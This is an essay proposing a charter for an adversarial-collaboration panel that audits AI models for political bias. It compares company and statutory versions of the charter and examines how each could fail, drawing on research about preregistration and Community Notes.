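In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree run a study together. The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania lists three rules: each side must describe the other's position in a way the other accepts, both must agree in advance on a fair test that could change their minds, and they must publish together whatever the results.

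The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed adversarial collaboration, learned why the agreement has to come first from experiments with his wife, Anne Treisman. They would agree that a certain result would count against one of them, but when they got that result, that person would find a clever reason within minutes why it didn't count. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman called this a gain of 15 IQ points. His later protocol therefore had a trusted arbiter keep records, and it let each side propose one more experiment after seeing the first result.

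Few people who take part in adversarial collaborations change their minds. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most found the work harder than usual at the start, but said conflicts were minor and the results good. All 29 had finished or nearly finished their projects, so the sample leaves out people who gave up. A party activist also has less to gain from a joint finding than a scientist who wants a publication. The method is still useful for an audit, because each side must raise any objections to a question before knowing whom the answer helps.

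### Registering the method first

Researchers register a study by posting a dated, public description of its methods before they collect data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows why tests of language models need registration. She tested whether models' estimates drift toward a number they have just seen, and ran the test in 2,430 reasonable ways. Depending on the setup, the models showed a strong effect, no effect or a strong effect in the opposite direction. Her registration template covers the exact prompts, the model version, the judge model, the treatment of refusals and how many versions of the test the researcher tried first.

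But anyone can test a public model in secret, find a setup that gives the answer they want, and then register that setup. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the test before the next model comes out and running it on that model. When they tried this with setups that had produced false findings on earlier models, the false finding disappeared on the next model in about 73 percent of cases.

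That leaves more than a quarter, and political audits may do worse. One sentence presenting the asker as a conservative Republican changed the answers of all six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested, so a similar trick would probably work on another model. Registration stops an auditor from changing a rigged question later, but it takes an opponent to notice the rigging.

### The two versions

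Both versions share these clauses:

- **Task.** Twice a year, the panel tests whether the model treats requests from different political sides alike, and reports faults in either direction.
- **Members.** Two members come from lists supplied by groups on the left, two from groups on the right, and two from groups tied to neither. Three technical members are experts in model testing, statistics and survey research. All serve one three-year term.
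- **Selection.** An outside screener checks each nominee's expertise and conflicts of interest, then forms a pool of 12 for each pair of political seats. Each major party's side may strike two names from every pool, and a lottery fills the seats. The technical members come by lottery from lists of four qualified people per seat.
- **Conflicts.** The screener applies bars on shares and recent paid party work. For two years after leaving, members can't work for the company, a party or the administration.
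- **Topics.** Each political pair chooses a third of the topics, and nobody can veto another pair's choice.
- **Standard.** Four of the six political members, including at least one from each pair, must approve the prompts and scoring rules. Declaring a fact settled takes the same vote. If the vote fails, the report gives the score both with and without the disputed answers.
- **Ratings.** A random sample of the public rates some of the answers. An answer passes if 60 percent of Democrats, of Republicans and of everyone else call it fair.
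- **Registration.** The panel deposits its full plan with an independent archive, which keeps it sealed until publication. The plan applies to the next model released.
- **Publication.** The technical members score the answers in the last week, and the archive publishes everything on March 1 and September 1. Nobody votes on the findings.
- **Dissent.** Any member may attach an objection, but must say whether they voted for the rule they now object to. Each pair may also register one follow-up test.

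The deposit is sealed so that the company can't see the questions and train its model on them. This follows *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI abilities. The standard gives full credit for registering with a credible third party instead of in public.

| Clause | Company version | Agency version |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Contract with the nominating groups | Statute |
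| Who screens | An accounting firm with no other work for the company | GAO, Congress's audit office |
| Who strikes names | Each side's nominating groups | The four party leaders in Congress, one name each per pool |
| Removal | For serious cause, if an arbitrator agrees | By the president, with written reasons |
| Vacancies | Lottery from the same pool | The same, within 30 days |
| Access | The product that customers use, with its system prompt, and a tally of what users ask about | The same, as a condition of federal contracts |
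| Money | Three years' costs, including legal defense, paid in advance to a bank | Three years' funding in one appropriation |
| Who can enforce | The nominating groups, before an arbitrator | The nominating groups and affected vendors, in court |
| Amendment | Consent of groups on both sides, from the next audit | A new statute |

### An official replaces the panel

A president who dislikes a draft plan might fire all nine members, as Kennedy fired 17. In the agency version, the vacancy clause would then require replacements to be drawn by lottery, so the president would choose none of them. After four strikes, each political pool has eight names for two seats and each technical list has four names for one, so the president would have to fire four whole panels to run out of people. If officials refused to hold the lottery, the nominating groups or a vendor could sue, because the statute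 lets them challenge the panel's membership before an agency acts on a finding.

The president can still ignore the panel, as health officials did when they bypassed the vaccine committee in January 2026, or ask Congress to abolish it. A lawsuit could also take longer than several audits. A president might argue that Congress can't choose the executive's advisers, but that objection is probably weaker if the panel only publishes findings and can't itself reject a vendor.

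In the company version, a chief executive who wants to remove a member has to convince an arbitrator that the member did something seriously wrong. The simplest way to avoid this is to let the contract expire after three years.

### A company drops an embarrassing topic

Suppose an AI company lobbies for a particular law on AI, and its model's arguments for that law are warmer than its arguments against it. The company would like the audit to leave out AI regulation. Under the topics clause, the company has no vote, and one pair of members can keep the topic in. If someone removed the topic later, the archive's copy of the plan would reveal the change. The nominating groups can take the company to arbitration. In the agency version, they can sue, and an agency can withhold payment from a vendor that blocks the test.

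The clause can't help with topics that none of the members think of. Anthropic learned from its own users' conversations how often people ask for help with judicial races. The access clause requires a tally of topics for this reason, but the company compiles the tally and could hide an awkward subject under "other". It could also train its model to say very little about AI regulation, and a model that is equally uninformative to both sides would pass the audit.

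### A funder threatens to withdraw

After a bad score in the first year, the company says it will stop paying. It can't withhold the money, because the bank already holds it and must release it on fixed dates. The bank and the arbitrator enforce this clause. The advance covers legal costs because the Stanford researchers found that lawsuits can wear an auditor down. California's constitution similarly requires the legislature to pay for defending the commission's maps.

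The agency version is weaker here because Congress can take back money it has appropriated. It would have to pass a law to do so, which would at least make the threat public.

In both versions, the threat returns near the end of the third year, when someone must decide whether to fund three more years. Members serve only one term, so they have no reappointment to protect, but their staff may well want to keep their jobs.

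### A party nominates loyalists without expertise

The screener rejects nominees who don't meet the seat descriptions, and the other side's groups can challenge a doubtful nominee before the lottery. If the screener approves loyalists anyway, the strikes and the lottery reduce their chances of getting a seat. The table assumes that opponents strike two loyalists from a pool and that the party strikes two of its own more independent nominees.

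| Loyalists among the 12 (invented) | Left after strikes | Chance of winning both seats | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 of 8 | 4% | 46% |
| 6 | 4 of 8 | 21% | 79% |
| 8 | 6 of 8 | 54% | 96% |

One loyalist can't do much, because the other member of the pair can cast the vote that the standard requires, but if both are loyalists, they can block every plan. The lottery therefore protects well against a few loyalists but poorly against a party that fills most of its list with them. Spreading the nominations among several groups on each side helps, but an expert who is also a loyalist will pass every check.

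### A member leaks or delays a finding before an election

A member who wants to hide a bad score until after a November election can't delay publication, because the archive publishes on September 1 whatever the panel does. If the technical members haven't finished scoring by then, the archive releases the raw answers and the plan, so anyone can score them.

Leaks are harder to prevent. No score exists until the last week of August, so a member can reveal the result only a few days early, at least two months before the vote. The arbitrator or the president can remove the leaker, but that doesn't undo the leak. A member could also keep a few of the model's worst answers and give them to a newspaper in October, or invent a finding. The panel could use the published data to show that the answers were unrepresentative, but probably not before people had voted.

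The fixed dates have a price too. A model released in mid-September would go through the whole campaign without an official audit.

### What the charter costs

Any political pair can cause a deadlock by voting together against a plan, so the charter needs a fallback. The simplest is to rerun the last approved plan or, if there isn't one, have the technical members write the first. But this gives a party that likes the old plan a reason to block every new one. Members may be tempted to break a deadlock with vague wording, which seems unlikely to win over an opponent. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity* found that vaguer statements drew strong agreement less often and lukewarm agreement more often, while disagreement barely changed.

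The process is slow, and two audits a year will miss some models entirely. Kahneman and a friendly opponent, Gary Klein, took six or seven years to write one paper. Even on Community Notes, where people only have to click, Truong and colleagues report that notes take an average of 26 hours to appear.

*False balance* is the most serious drawback. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of X's system across languages, cites a report that 74 percent of accurate notes correcting election misinformation never won enough agreement to appear. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analyzed 212.9 million ratings and found that X published 27.2 percent of notes about scams but only 9.0 percent of those about COVID and vaccines and 7.4 percent of those about elections. They also found a second division among raters, which they interpret as one over trust in institutions. Among heavily rated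 notes that hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5 percent of those that didn't divide raters in this second way either, but only 11.7 percent of those that divided them most.

Under the charter, two members could keep "vaccines do not cause autism" off the list of settled facts. A model that gave the correct answer would then count as one-sided in one of the two published scores. Publishing both scores limits the damage, but it makes a fringe claim look like one side of a reasonable dispute. A better charter would probably keep factual questions out of the bias score and have subject experts test accuracy separately. The parties would then fight over who picks the experts, but expertise on vaccines is at least easier to check than neutrality.

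*Other views.* Libertarians, Greens, socialists and people with no interest in politics share the third pair of seats. If Democrats and Republicans agree on something, an answer that ignores everyone else can still pass, as long as 60 percent of the remaining raters don't mind. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns that scoring agreement along a single line can marginalize minorities. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) examines proportional representation as an alternative, which gives smaller groups a share of the selected opinions. The charter does a little of this by letting the third pair choose a third of the topics.

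The charter would be harder to apply in some other countries. Sweden has eight parties in parliament, so a pair of seats for each would mean 16 political members and eight possible vetoes. A test that works for any number of parties would be easier to use there. *Polistemics* (2026) gives models the same evidence with real party names and then with labels such as "Party A", to see whether the name changes the treatment. Small languages also have fewer people to do the rating. Andreou and Sirivianos found that Greek notes on X attracted a median of 19 ratings, against 37 overall. Every clause also depends on a screener, an archive and a court that the government doesn't control. In a country without them, a ruling party could adopt the whole charter and still control the results.
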